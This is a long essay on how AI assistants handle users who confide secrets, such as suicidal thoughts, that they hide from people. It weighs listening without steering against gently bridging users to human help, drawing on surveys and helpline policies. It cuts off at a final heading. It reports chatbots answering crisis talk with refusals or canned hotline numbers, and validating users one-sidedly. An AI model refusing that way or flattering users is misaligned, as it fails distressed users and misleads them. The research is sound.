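# When an AI is the only confidant: how an assistant should treat users who hide something from other people

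## Who tells an AI what they hide from people, and why

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude mostly for writing, study and practical questions, but many also talk to them about illness, money, sex and family trouble, and some tell an assistant things they tell no human being. People disagree about how the assistant should treat these users. Some think it should listen and help without steering the user towards telling anyone. Others think it should help now and prepare the user, at the user's own pace, to reach a person. Still others think that above some level of danger a human must get involved, even if the user objects.

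In May 2026, Elon University in the United States ran a survey that let people write down what they tell AI and would not tell anyone else. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the university's Imagining the Digital Future Center, includes an answer from a person with bipolar II disorder and an anxiety disorder who has loved ones and a therapist. This person tells only the chatbot how deep the problems go, including thoughts of suicide, because the loved ones would worry and, as the person wrote of the therapist, "I don't want him to force me into inpatient therapy." Most of the other answers are less grave. One respondent values friends and family but deals with hair loss mostly alone, with the AI's help. Another puts on "a fake smile" so that friends and family do not worry, and tells the AI about the depression behind it.

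Researchers who count the people confiding in chatbots usually group users who hide something from the people in their lives with those who cannot get help, perhaps because a therapist costs too much, and those who have nobody to talk to. The respondent with bipolar disorder has both a therapist and people who care, but hides something from all of them.

Secrecy, the cost of therapy and loneliness are separate reasons for confiding in an AI, though the same person can have more than one. Ipsos BVA's *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes Européens* (2026), commissioned by the French data-protection authority CNIL and the insurer Groupe VYV, covers 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. Of the 475 young French people who had used AI for personal or intimate problems, 35% said they wanted to talk about things they tell nobody, while 19% gave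 the cost of a psychologist as a reason. CRÉDOC, a French research centre, found that 40% of people who use AI for its company feel alone always or often, against 18% of everyone else. Cheaper care helps people who cannot afford a therapist, and company helps people who are lonely, but neither does much for someone who already has friends and a therapist and needs to hide something from them.

### What the words mean

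A secret is information that a person intends to keep from at least one other person, whether or not anyone asks. A woman who hides her drinking from her husband has a secret even if she has told her sister. Someone who never mentions a dull dental appointment isn't keeping a secret, because they don't intend to hide it. A confidant is a person, or in this report an AI, that someone tells a secret to.

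Many of the secrets that matter most are concealable stigmas, which are discredited traits or histories that others cannot see unless someone tells them, such as suicidal thoughts, addiction, or being gay in a hostile home. People often hide them because of anticipated stigma, which *Disclosure is not destigmatization* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines as the expectation that others will judge, reject or devalue a person. The term should also cover the expectation of penalties. The Elon respondent, for example, seems to fear being hospitalized more than the therapist's contempt. The expectation can keep someone quiet whether or not it is correct.

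Here, "disclosure" means telling another person the secret, and "confiding" means telling the AI. Much of the literature, including Chen and colleagues, uses "disclosure" for both, which obscures the fact that a person can confide in a chatbot every night for a year without disclosing anything. Chen and colleagues still make the distinction in other terms, arguing that a chatbot usually works as a "stigma buffer" that spares people the reactions they dread without changing what anyone thinks of their condition, so someone may talk freely about depression to a chatbot and still hide it from clinicians, family and employers.

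A conversation is anonymous when the listener does not know who is speaking, as when a caller does not give a helpline their name. In a confidential conversation, such as one between a patient and a doctor, the listener may know who is speaking but promises not to repeat what they hear. An AI chat does not fit either description neatly. Users often describe it as anonymous, yet many of them have logged in to an account, and in the Elon survey only 31% had a lot of trust or complete trust that their conversations were private and confidential.

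### How many people do this

No survey counts these people directly. Several come close, and their questions differ enough that the exact wording matters more than the percentages.

The best sample comes from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 through a panel run by RAND, a research organisation. After weighting, 19.2% said they had asked a chatbot for advice about their mental health, described in the question as feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. That was up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. Of the users in the 2025 survey, 63.3% had told nobody that they used a chatbot this way, 28.0% had told a friend, and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician.

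The 63.3% is the share of young users who had told no one about the chatbot, and some of them may have told someone about their troubles. A girl may have talked to her mother about her panic attacks for months and never thought to mention ChatGPT. Disclosing the chatbot doesn't mean disclosing the trouble either, since a boy may joke with friends that he vents to a bot but not tell them what he vents about. Young people who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months were more likely than the rest to have asked a chatbot (27.7% had), so a good part of the users are not hiding their troubles from doctors altogether. Users who had spoken to a physician were also not detectably more or less likely to have told someone about the chatbot, although fewer than 200 users answered and the margin of error is wide. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults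 Use AI Chatbots* (2026) presents the finding as private use "without the knowledge of parents, clinicians or other adults", which is a fair description of the chatbot use but may not be true of the distress.

*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026), a smaller Belgian survey, raises the same difficulty. It found 73 psychology students who had used chatbots for mental health support. Of the 42 who were or had been in therapy, 35 (83.3%) had not told their therapist about it. But half of the 42 had finished therapy, some perhaps before they first used a chatbot.

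Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center came closer to asking about secrets. Between May 18 and 22, 2026, it surveyed 1,000 American adults who had used a language model, such as ChatGPT, for at least one social or emotional purpose in the past six months. It asked them: "Do you ever tell AI things that you would NOT tell other people?" 39% said yes, with a margin of error of 3.68 points. Such users make up 27% of American adults online, so the 39% comes to about one in ten online adults. That leaves out anyone who asks a chatbot about an embarrassing rash but never uses it for company or advice. Amusing oneself also counted as a social purpose, and the written answers mention miscarriages, sexual abuse and self-harm, but also fertiliser weights, a passion for singing, and wipes flushed down a landlord's toilet. Some of these people have no secret, only a subject that bores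 their friends. On the other hand, a survey is a poor way to learn about secretive people. One respondent wrote, "If I don't tell other people why would I tell it to you?"

Two more American polls both found 32%, but they asked different groups different questions, so the agreement means less than it seems to. Verasight's *A third have told an AI something they haven't told the people* (2025) surveyed only 353 adults, in September 2025, with a margin of error of 6.8 points. Respondents could tick "Told the AI something you haven't told people close to you" for the past 30 days. "Haven't told" is a far looser test than Elon's "would not tell" because it includes things that haven't come up yet, which probably explains much of why a third of all adults ticked it. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 adults, from June 2026, the 32% is a share of AI users. They had confided something to a chatbot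 that they kept from at least one of a therapist or doctor, a colleague, a parent or a close friend. The company's write-up sometimes makes a stronger claim, at one point describing the figure for parents, 43%, as things they had "never shared with another person". DuckDuckGo is known for selling privacy and offers its own private chatbot service, so it has an interest in large numbers. It also did not weight the results.

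In January 2026, Ipsos BVA asked young people in four European countries whom they found it easy to talk to about their problems, and friends ranked first in every country, ahead of AI tools. In France, 68% found it easy with friends, 61% with parents, 51% with AI, 49% with a health professional such as a family doctor and 37% with a psychologist. (Barbier and Marchandon (2026), reporting for Reuters, mistakenly gave these French figures as the results for all four countries.) In the other three countries, 56% or 57% found it easy with AI, and in one of them slightly more people found it easy with AI than with parents.

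The order changes among the French respondents whose answers to a standard screening questionnaire pointed to an anxiety disorder. They found AI easiest to talk to, at 58%, compared with 55% for friends and 36% for parents. Anxious users were also more likely to say that they tell AI things they tell nobody else, at 43% compared with 31% of other users. So the average finding, that people remain easier to talk to, is weakest for those with the most to talk about. A single survey can't show whether anxiety leads people to confide in AI or whether people who find their parents hard to talk to become anxious.

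### Why people tell a machine

Users mostly name judgment and gossip as the risks of confiding in a person. *Generative Confidants* (2026), an interview and diary study, found that 17 of its 24 participants chose AI partly because it felt safer from both. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), users of companion chatbots similarly said that a bot is outside their circle of friends, so it cannot gossip and nothing they tell it will sour a friendship. Other users want to protect the listener. Adolescents interviewed for *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* often felt that they were a burden, and one liked that "you can rant guilt free to a bot because you're not being annoying."

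Researchers studied this question long before chatbots. In 1973, a team of psychiatrists had a computer ask patients about suicidal thoughts. The patients answered more honestly than they did with the usual methods, and they preferred the computer interview. A 1996 meta-analysis found that people reveal more on computer forms than on traditional ones, especially when the information is illegal, unethical or shameful. These results don't establish the cause, because using a computer removes both the interviewer and the belief that someone is judging each answer as the person gives it.

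For *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California recruited 239 adults through Craigslist. Each participant talked aloud to an animated interviewer on a screen, which asked about symptoms, nodded and offered sympathy. No other person was in the room. The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer. They told the others that it was "like a puppet", controlled by a colleague next door who could see and hear them. A person actually ran some sessions and software ran others, regardless of which story the participant had heard, so the researchers could separate what participants believed from what was true.

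Participants who thought they were talking to software scored lower on fear of negative evaluation (16.5 against 18.6) and on impression management, the effort to look good to others (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a person actually ran the interviewer made no difference to either score. One participant said of the supposed listeners next door, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." USC Today, the university's news site, reported the journal version of the study, led by Gale Lucas, as evidence that people are more honest about symptoms when they believe no human is observing.

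The evidence is weaker than that. The researchers measured how people felt about opening up, not what they revealed. Only 154 of the 239 participants remained after exclusions, mainly of people who did not believe the story or whose hidden operator had learned of it, and this weakens the random assignment. Gratch and colleagues also give the effect on fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but the means and errors they print imply something closer to 0.4. Later work by Lucas and others, which Chen and colleagues describe, found an effect in the same direction where the stakes were real. American service members reported more mental health symptoms to a virtual interviewer than on the standard assessment after deployment. Answers to that assessment enter their military health records, and service members fear they could lose postings or security clearances as a result, so contempt is not the only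 reason people hide things.

In 2018, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner tested whether people benefit less from confiding in a partner they believe is a chatbot. By Ho's account in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, participants talked either about a concern and how they felt about it or about their schedule for the day. Some believed their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person, but every partner was a person. *Replika in the Metaverse* reports that, among the 98 participants, those who thought they were talking to a chatbot gained as much, emotionally and psychologically, as those who knew their partner was human, and that the benefit came from talking about feelings rather than facts. This is good evidence that people can find relief in confiding even when they believe the listener is a machine. It can't show that a real chatbot's replies would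 help as much, because people wrote all the replies. A sample of 98 could also easily miss a moderate difference.

Newer experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) expected people to open up more to a chatbot than to a doctor, but found the reverse. Their 373 online participants imagined a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" The wording was the same for everyone, and only the supposed listener changed. Willingness to reveal private information averaged 4.78 with a doctor face to face, 4.23 with a doctor online and 3.85 with a chatbot, and participants felt no less inhibited with the chatbot than with either doctor. The difference between the chatbot and the face-to-face doctor is reliable,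 but the comparison with the online doctor is less so, because many participants in that group also thought they had been chatting with a machine.

A small study by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* that 22 adults wrote longer answers to a chatbot introduced as "Sam", a human research assistant, than to an identical one called "Chatbot D12". Most of them suspected that both were bots. But the conversations were about work, health and social life, subjects few people guard closely, and the answers to D12 carried more emotion. *Can Large Language Models Support University Counseling?*, by contrast, found that an agent running on a language model made students more willing to open up, and attributes part of the increase to their sense that the agent understood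 them. So how a machine behaves affects what people tell it, apart from the fact that it is a machine.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Alsaad and colleagues recruited from the general public and assigned each person a listener, and an average adult with an imaginary symptom has good reason to prefer a doctor, who can treat it. Outside the laboratory, people choose their listener. Those who chose AI in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) thought it far less judgmental than a person and also more confidential. The user with a secret probably belongs to this self-selected group, and the doctor's power to act can be that user's whole reason for not telling one. The experiments therefore support the fairly narrow claim that believing no human is listening lowers the fear of judgment, which matters most to people who already have something to fear. They do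 not show that everyone is more truthful with machines.

### Why the usual referral is awkward here

When a conversation turns to distress, the standard response is to suggest that the user contact a professional, a helpline or someone they know. This is useful to a person who did not know that help existed, but the Elon respondent with bipolar disorder already has a therapist. Telling this respondent to "talk to your therapist or to someone you trust" directs them to the people they have decided not to tell. It does not address their reasons, which are that their family would worry and that they might be forced to stay in hospital. It can also suggest that the assistant, the one listener who seemed safe, does not want to listen.

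Helpline callers can talk to a stranger without giving their name, but they still have to confide in a human being. Many of the adolescents in the self-injury study described bad experiences of seeking help or of telling someone new, and one found that AI "ends up being more personable than the 988 helpline", the American crisis line.

The referral may still be right, because the respondent may be mistaken about how the therapist would react to suicidal thoughts, and a person at real risk may need things that no chatbot can give. Mentioning danger also doesn't always drive such users away. Another person in the Elon survey tells AI about a long mental health history with complete honesty, "no matter how scary to people in my circle it might seem", and says the AI always checks whether there is any intention to act and then leaves room to keep talking.

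## The case for keeping the confidence without steering

Helplines have made the fullest case for listening without steering, the keep-the-confidence view, though they had human volunteers in mind and not AI.

The first argument is that users know more about their own situation than the assistant does. A man who has had suicidal thoughts for ten years can compare tonight with other nights and remembers what his wife did the last time he told her, while the assistant has only what he types. Trans Lifeline's *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?*, which explains the policy of an American phone line that trans people run for one another, similarly says that for many suicidal callers such thoughts are chronic, a response to trauma, and manageable. A listener who treats every mention as an emergency will often misjudge these callers.

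Hiding something can also be a sensible defence, because people may be right about the harm that would follow if others found out. Trans Lifeline hears from young callers who mentioned suicidal thoughts to another helpline, which then sent emergency services. Many had not told their families that they were trans, and the visit could reveal it, leading to abuse, rejection and sometimes homelessness. Adults may face an ambulance bill they can't pay, or a record of involuntary commitment that counts against them when they later seek gender-affirming surgery.

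A listener who keeps urging users to tell someone else implies that they were wrong to keep quiet, and so becomes another person to hide things from.

A user who is pushed to tell other people may stop talking or go elsewhere, and then the assistant can't help. Callers to Trans Lifeline often ask whether the operator will call someone if they say how they feel. The hotline reports that countless callers won't discuss even walking the dog until they are promised that nobody will call the authorities, and that after the promise they often move on to harder subjects. Its advice to friends, *Why to not call the police on trans people in crisis*, warns that someone whose trust is broken may say nothing next time. Leaving a chatbot is easier than leaving a friend, because the user only has to close the window or open a less careful chatbot. An assistant that keeps the confidence therefore hears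 more and can still help.

Even someone who thinks users often misjudge their own danger can accept that advice does them no good if it drives them away.

### How two helplines apply it

Samaritans, a British charity whose volunteers listen to people in distress, includes "people making their own decisions" among its values in *Our mission vision and values*, because "telling people what to do takes responsibility away from them." The charity gives a more practical reason for confidentiality, which is that people who feel safe are more likely to be open. Mishara and Weisstub (2024), in *Moral Dilemmas in Helpline Rescue Policies*, contrast Samaritans, which respects a caller's right to decide to die by suicide, with American helplines that must send emergency services during an attempt even against the caller's will.

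Even Samaritans, the best-known non-directive helpline, does not keep every confidence. The volunteer-management journal e-Volunteerism records that some branches abroad once offered "absolute confidentiality", with no exception for the caller's age or state of mind. Under Samaritans' *How we safeguard vulnerable children and adults*, the charity may now tell someone else when it believes a caller cannot make their own decisions. That covers all children, and adults who, for example, don't understand the risks or lose consciousness during the call. The privacy statement of a London Samaritans branch adds exceptions for court orders, bomb warnings and threats to volunteers. The charity can usually act only if the caller has given identifying details, and callers choose what to give. In one year, according to Samaritans' *Our principles*, volunteers raised 3,790 safeguarding concerns about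 callers, and the charity made 1,198 referrals to outside services such as the ambulance service or the police. Those are small numbers for a charity that handles millions of contacts a year.

Trans Lifeline makes fewer exceptions. It calls the authorities only if the caller asks, if there is a credible threat to a third party, or if the law on child abuse and neglect requires it, so danger to the caller alone is not enough. In *Safe Hotlines*, it also says all hotlines should state their policy up front, so that callers know what to expect before they speak.

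Trans Lifeline's evidence includes an October 2015 survey of about 800 trans Americans. About 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and more than half of those said they felt unsafe calling one in a crisis. About a quarter of respondents said that a crisis call had brought them into contact with police or emergency personnel, and one in five had been held involuntarily in psychiatric care. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if only 30% had ever called a hotline, a quarter of the whole sample would be most of the callers. Other people may have made some of the calls, or the quarter may refer to a smaller group. The survey is reasonable evidence that fear of intervention keeps some people from calling, but it doesn't establish how many. Trans Lifeline also writes that its approach succeeds more often than one that violates callers' trust, but gives no figures.

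Most of Trans Lifeline's reasons for not calling emergency services concern armed police, hospitals and bills. Those reasons don't apply when an assistant suggests talking to a sister, because nobody comes to the user's home and the user can ignore the suggestion. The case against mentioning other people therefore has to rely on Samaritans' point about responsibility and on what users say about being judged.

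### What users say

Purohit and Heuer (2026), in *A Conditional Companion*, interviewed 20 people in the UK who reported diagnoses such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder and who used AI for support. A 23-year-old man had withheld things from his therapist because he didn't feel able to share them, even though he knew he could. He said of ChatGPT, "I know it wouldn't judge me." He also didn't want to burden his father, who had cancer. A 46-year-old man preferred to discuss sexual anxiety with Microsoft's Copilot because he said talking to a counsellor or doctor about it would be too embarrassing. A 55-year-old woman had friends but didn't want to lean on them.

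In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) heard much the same from 18 American users. One took problems to a chatbot because friends and family get tired of constant complaints. Another felt judged by real people "even though they're not judging", which suggests that a kind listener may not remove the fear of being judged.

The evidence on mothers comes mainly from *Beyond Judgment* (Sharmin and Ratna, 2026), for which two researchers in Bangladesh surveyed 107 pregnant women and mothers online in January 2026. Twenty of them also answered an open question. One mother asked ChatGPT about meals for her underweight daughter because people criticised her for not feeding the child properly or for restricting her diet whenever she raised the subject. Another, afraid of being judged after her baby son fell, used Google rather than ChatGPT to find out what to check. Both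 women wanted information without being judged, and an assistant can give it. It has little reason to steer a mother who asks about meals towards the people who criticise her.

Four in five of the women preferred AI at least occasionally because it did not judge them, but only one in five did so often or always. When asked to weigh accuracy against warmth, 57% said they still missed human warmth, and 10% said the absence of judgment mattered more.

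Some people who hide things also want some steering. When the 55-year-old who would not lean on her friends told ChatGPT that she was really low, it told her to call her GP, which she found "very helpful". A woman of 62 in the same study thought it would be a benefit if ChatGPT could tell her therapist what she was actually thinking. The American who didn't want to tire friends and family also wished for somebody to talk to. Nine of Purohit and Heuer's 20 participants thought a chatbot was inadequate in a crisis. Their reluctance to tell people did not amount to asking the assistant never to mention anyone.

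These three studies can't test whether pushing drives users away, because none compared an assistant that pushes with one that doesn't. All three recruited people through their use of AI or asked them about it, so someone who stopped using an assistant for good after its third helpline number would probably not have volunteered. Purohit and Heuer's participants had all been in therapy, which may have taught them a chatbot's limits. The researchers also excluded people with bipolar disorder, so the Elon respondent who feared inpatient treatment would not have qualified. Sharmin and Ratna recruited through Facebook groups and asked participants to pass the survey on. Such studies can show that a reason for secrecy exists and makes sense to the person who has it, but not how common it is or what people who expect to call a doctor in a crisis would actually do.

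### Does silence amount to approval?

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she drinks alone and hides it from her husband. The assistant can help her cut down and never mention him without approving of the hiding, though it may seem to approve. Samaritans' policy on assisted dying suggests why. The charity takes no position on whether assisted dying is right or what the law should be. Its *Assisted Dying Policy Brief* explains that judging whose suffering is sufficient could make people doubt that they would get non-judgmental support. A listener who is open to everyone has to leave many questions alone, without approving or disapproving.

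The reply works less well for chatbots, which often do not stay neutral. Participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study described one-sided validation, in which the chatbot sides with the user. If the woman writes that her husband would never understand and the assistant agrees, it has endorsed a prediction about a man it knows only from her account. To keep the confidence without steering, the assistant must avoid such agreement as carefully as it avoids telling her to confess. It can still ask what she thinks he would do, just as Samaritans volunteers ask callers questions to help them explore their feelings and reach their own decisions.

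### Choices made in despair, and by children

Respect for a person's choice is hardest to defend when the person is suicidal. In *Ethical Perspectives to Guide Decision-Making* (2024), Mishara and Weisstub discuss the philosopher Jacques Choron's test for a rational suicide: the person has no psychiatric disorder, their reasoning is unimpaired, and most people in their culture could at least understand their motives. Few suicides would meet this test, since most people who die by suicide have a mental disorder, and researchers almost always find ambivalence about dying. Momtazian and McCarthy (2024) report similar reasoning from a panel of helpline experts in *Suicide Calls*, guidance for student-run listening services called Nightlines. Despair can narrow a person's thinking until only two options seem to remain, and many people who survive an attempt were unsure until the last moment. A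 listener who defers to a person's decision to die tonight may therefore override what that person would want tomorrow.

Defenders of the view can answer that the user is usually deciding whether to tell someone, not whether to die. A person could share the Elon respondent's wish to stay out of hospital even on a good day. Defenders can add that ambivalence is a reason to keep talking. Momtazian and McCarthy recommend offering help more than once, because a caller who refuses it at first may accept it later in the same call. They also cite a study in which clients preferred helpers who treated them as active participants, while professionals favoured a more authoritarian style. But their guidance does not defer to the caller completely. If a caller gives a specific location, a Nightline may treat that as implicit consent to send help. An AI company that reads the location from the user's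 account could not claim the same consent, because the user never offered it.

Despair can also distort people's reasons for keeping quiet. Trans Lifeline lists the feeling of being a burden to others among the main factors that keep its callers suicidal. Several interviewees gave this feeling as their reason for not telling friends or family. When a suicidal user writes that the family is better off not knowing, an assistant that accepts this may be treating a symptom of despair as a sound judgment. The helpline's own account of suicide therefore raises a serious problem for the claim that users know their own danger best.

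Even services that refuse to act without consent disagree about children. Stand with Trans' *Trans Lifeline Library*, a guide to crisis lines, distinguishes services that never contact emergency services without permission, whatever the caller's age, from those that make exceptions for the safety of minors. Children have less experience judging danger, but they also depend more on their household. A gay 14-year-old in a hostile home cannot move out if the secret gets back to his parents. That is a strong reason not to push him towards his parents, but a much weaker reason not to mention a teacher or a doctor. Defenders of not steering can reply that a child has little control over whom the teacher tells next. That is a reason to find out what the teacher would have to pass on, which goes further than listening but stops short of pushing him to confide.

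### Declining to push, helping to hide and advising secrecy

An assistant that declines to push leaves it to the user to bring up other people. That is different from writing an excuse for a missed shift so that an employer won't find out about the user's drinking, and both are different from telling the user not to let the family know.

This view rules out advising secrecy as well as advising disclosure, because both are steering and Samaritans' objection to telling people what to do applies to both. It doesn't justify avoiding the subject when the user raises it. Trans Lifeline calls for help when a caller asks, and the assistant should likewise answer a user who wants to talk through whether to tell a sister, or who wants a helpline's number.

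Helping a user hide something is harder to judge. If the 14-year-old asks how to answer his father's questions about Saturday night without giving himself away, the assistant can help protect him from his father. If a man asks how to hide his drinking from a doctor who is about to prescribe a drug that is dangerous with alcohol, the same kind of help could injure him. Both are choosing who knows, so respect for autonomy can't explain why the assistant should help one and not the other. The difference is the harm that the concealment prevents or allows, and a defender of the view has to consider that too.

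The helplines also differ from an AI in that their callers are already talking to a person. Samaritans count human contact among their values because another person's time, attention and empathy meet "a fundamental emotional need". Trans Lifeline's operators are all trans and draw on experiences they share with callers. When a volunteer doesn't suggest telling the family, at least one person still knows what the caller is hiding. A user who confides only in an AI may have nobody who knows, and the principles that justify a volunteer's restraint were never meant to show that someone in danger can do without human contact.

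## The case for helping the user towards a person

On the bridge view, an assistant can help a user who confides only in an AI turn to a person, without pressing them to confess. The assistant helps with the current problem and, over one or more conversations, also prepares the user to tell someone, but the user decides whether and when to do so.

In a plain referral, the assistant names a source of help and often moves on, while in a supported referral it stays to help with whatever is stopping the user from acting. The woman who hides her drinking from her husband might get the number of an alcohol service from a plain referral. An assistant giving a supported one would ask what she thinks would happen if she rang. If she is afraid that the service would send letters to the house, the assistant can help her find out whether it would.

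### Readiness in stages

Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of the view in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*. They used the website and newsletter of the charity Mental Health America to find 53 American adults who had used AI in a mental health crisis, and asked each to write about one memorable occasion. They also interviewed 16 experts, six of them clinicians and the rest mostly advocates for groups such as students, rural people and LGBTQ+ people. A third of the 53 had turned to AI because they feared that people would judge them, and 26% because they did not want to burden anyone. Another common reason, unrelated to secrecy, was being unable to reach a professional or a friend at the time (32%).

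The researchers interpret these accounts with the stages of change model, which psychologists first developed by studying how people quit smoking. Ajmani and colleagues use its three middle stages, the first of which is contemplation, when a person admits there is a problem but isn't ready to act on it. They place people who open a chatbot in a crisis at this stage, because those people chose to look for some kind of help. A suicidal person may be contemplating both getting help and dying.

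An assistant can do most at the next stage, preparation. The experts suggested that it ask who in the user's life might be supportive, help the user rehearse what to say to them, explain what local services offer, and mention how common such troubles are so that the user feels less alone. One expert would ask, "do you have a place or person you can go to tomorrow for support?" A user who isn't ready for any of this can try a breathing or grounding exercise instead. Readiness comes and goes, so a user may need to rehearse the same conversation several times.

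Action, the third stage, means real contact with people, such as seeing a therapist or telling a friend what is wrong. Coping exercises don't count as action in this model, since they are meant to calm the user enough to go further.

The researchers therefore define a responsible response to a crisis as one that makes the user more ready to take a positive action supported by research and also reduces any intention to do harm. An assistant needs to do both. If a woman means to hurt herself tonight, the assistant needs to talk her through the night and also help her plan a talk with her sister on Saturday, because she will otherwise still be alone after tonight.

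The model's weak point is its first stage. Opening a chatbot shows that someone wants help, but it doesn't show that they want a person's help and haven't yet found the courage to ask for it. Some users have thought about telling people and decided against it, perhaps correctly. Under the model, they count as unready, and nothing they say could show that they have made up their minds. Anyone who holds the bridge view and takes secrecy seriously has to allow for users who have good reasons not to tell anyone else.

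Preparation can also turn into covert steering. One interviewee, an LGBTQ+ advocate, once designed an online quiz for people who were unsure about getting tested for sexually transmitted diseases. The quiz seemed tailored to each person's answers, but she wrote every question to inform them about testing and get them to a clinic. Ajmani and colleagues cite the quiz as an inspiration. This steering may be harmless when the goal is a clinic visit, but a user who is hiding something has reason to distrust the listener if they notice that every question pushes them towards the same choice. An assistant can avoid this by being open, for instance by saying that it thinks another person could help and asking whether the user wants to talk about that.

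### What the 53 people did next

After talking to the chatbot, 60% took what the researchers count as a positive action: 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Another 16% went to sleep, which the researchers treat as a sign that the danger had eased. Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one.

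The 60% figure overstates how often the AI served as a bridge to another person. Under the model, a coping exercise counts as preparation, so 38%, or about 20 people, went on to seek contact with a person. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of them would have done so anyway. One respondent described the chatbot as "a life-saving bridge when I couldn't access anything else" and called their regular therapist the next morning. The chatbot helped this respondent through the night, but they already had a person to tell.

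Ajmani and colleagues also don't report outcomes separately for people who feared judgment and people who couldn't reach anyone at that hour, although that breakdown is what matters for users with a secret. The sample probably leans towards good outcomes too, because people who follow a mental health charity already take an interest in getting help, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation they described. Only four of the 53 wrote that they had turned to AI while actively suicidal. The testimonies show that people can confide in an AI and then tell a person, but they are weak evidence that the first causes the second.

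In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied Reddit posts by people who had lost an AI companion, for example because a company changed or closed the service. They also want designers to make companions that help users build stronger relationships with other people, and they cite early evidence that people can practise conversations with a chatbot and then use the skills with others. But learning to make conversation is easier than revealing a secret, and a shy person who gets better at conversation may still have good reason to keep the secret.

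### Why a helpline number can feel like rejection

Some chatbots respond to signs of crisis with little more than a fixed message. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to companies' fear of being sued. It describes chatbots that readily discuss how to feel less sad but answer a question about dying with a refusal or a standard hotline referral. In its example, a teenager speaks about distress for the first time and gets a standard hotline number in return. The teenager may conclude that the subject is unwelcome and be less willing to raise it again with anyone.

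They argue this but did not test it on teenagers. However, one of the adults who wrote testimony for the earlier study described something similar. The chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and this person became more upset, did not call and went to sleep. The first reply also shows someone with a secret what can happen when they share it, so if the assistant immediately passes them on, they may expect people to do the same.

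Kaveladze and colleagues propose that chatbots act like community helpers, also called gatekeepers. These are teachers, religious leaders, friends and other people without clinical training who learn to recognise a crisis, respond with empathy and connect the person to help. In 1971, an early supporter described the approach as "against formal referral as a standard operating procedure" and preferred the routes that troubled people in a community already use.

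They adapt six of the helpers' principles. The chatbot should investigate warning signs by asking directly about risk, so that it can respond in proportion. It should engage and connect by staying supportive before and during a referral, without encouraging the user to depend on it. It should facilitate referral by looking with the user for practical, culturally familiar help. It should provide initial support to those who want it, for example by writing a safety plan (a list of warning signs, ways to cope and people to contact) or practising a call to a crisis line. It should reduce stigma by talking openly about mental health and not refusing hard subjects. Finally, it should acknowledge its limits, be open about privacy, and tell users that trained people are more reliable.

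The last of these matters more to a person with a secret than to most. People need to know who might read the chat before they can choose sensibly between a chatbot and a therapist. The first could cause trouble, since a user who fears being hospitalized may hear a direct question about suicide as the start of a process they can't stop. The Elon survey respondent liked that the AI always checks for intent and then leaves room to talk, which suggests that the question needn't end the conversation if the user can see what will happen after they answer.

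Kaveladze and colleagues have a conflict of interest. Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot, supported the work through its research arm, and seven of the 14 authors work there or did while preparing the article. The article suggests that governments might protect developers from liability if their products follow agreed guidelines for crisis support, which would benefit Microsoft. Two more authors work for LivingWorks, a company that trains people in suicide prevention. All ten people who wrote the testimony study also signed this article, so neither work independently corroborates the other. The argument about the teenager doesn't depend on who makes it, but the claim that companies would do better with less legal exposure needs support from people with less to gain.

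### What first-aiders do when someone refuses help

Mental health first aid offers older guidance, developed independently of AI companies. This course teaches the public how to help someone with a mental health problem until professional help arrives or the crisis passes. Betty Kitchener, a nurse, and Anthony Jorm, a researcher, started it in Australia in 2000.

Its guidelines come from Delphi studies, in which researchers collect advice from books, websites and courses and turn it into statements. Separate panels of professionals and of people who have lived with the problem, sometimes joined by carers, rate how important each statement is without meeting one another. They then see how others rated the disputed statements and rate those again. The guidelines usually keep only statements that at least 80% of each panel considers essential or important. They therefore record what professionals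 and people who have lived with the problem agree a helper should do. This agreement doesn't show that the advice works, and the panels had friends, relatives and colleagues in mind as the helpers.

The advice on reluctance fits the bridge view closely. If someone with depression doesn't want professional help, the first-aider should ask why. The person may worry about money, dislike their doctor or fear being sent to hospital, and the worry may be mistaken or solvable. If they still refuse after talking it over, the first-aider should respect the refusal and leave the offer open, unless the person seems at risk of harming themselves or someone else. The guidance is stricter for suicidal people. The first-aider should not promise to keep a suicide plan secret, but should still involve the person in deciding whom else to tell.

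With the Elon respondent who has bipolar disorder, the assistant should therefore first ask about the fear of forced inpatient treatment. In many places, suicidal thoughts alone do not meet the legal test for involuntary admission. A therapist can explain when they would and wouldn't act, and the respondent could ask about that in general terms before saying anything personal. Suggesting this would help the respondent decide whether to say more, though the therapist's answer may show that the fear was justified.

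### What developers have written down

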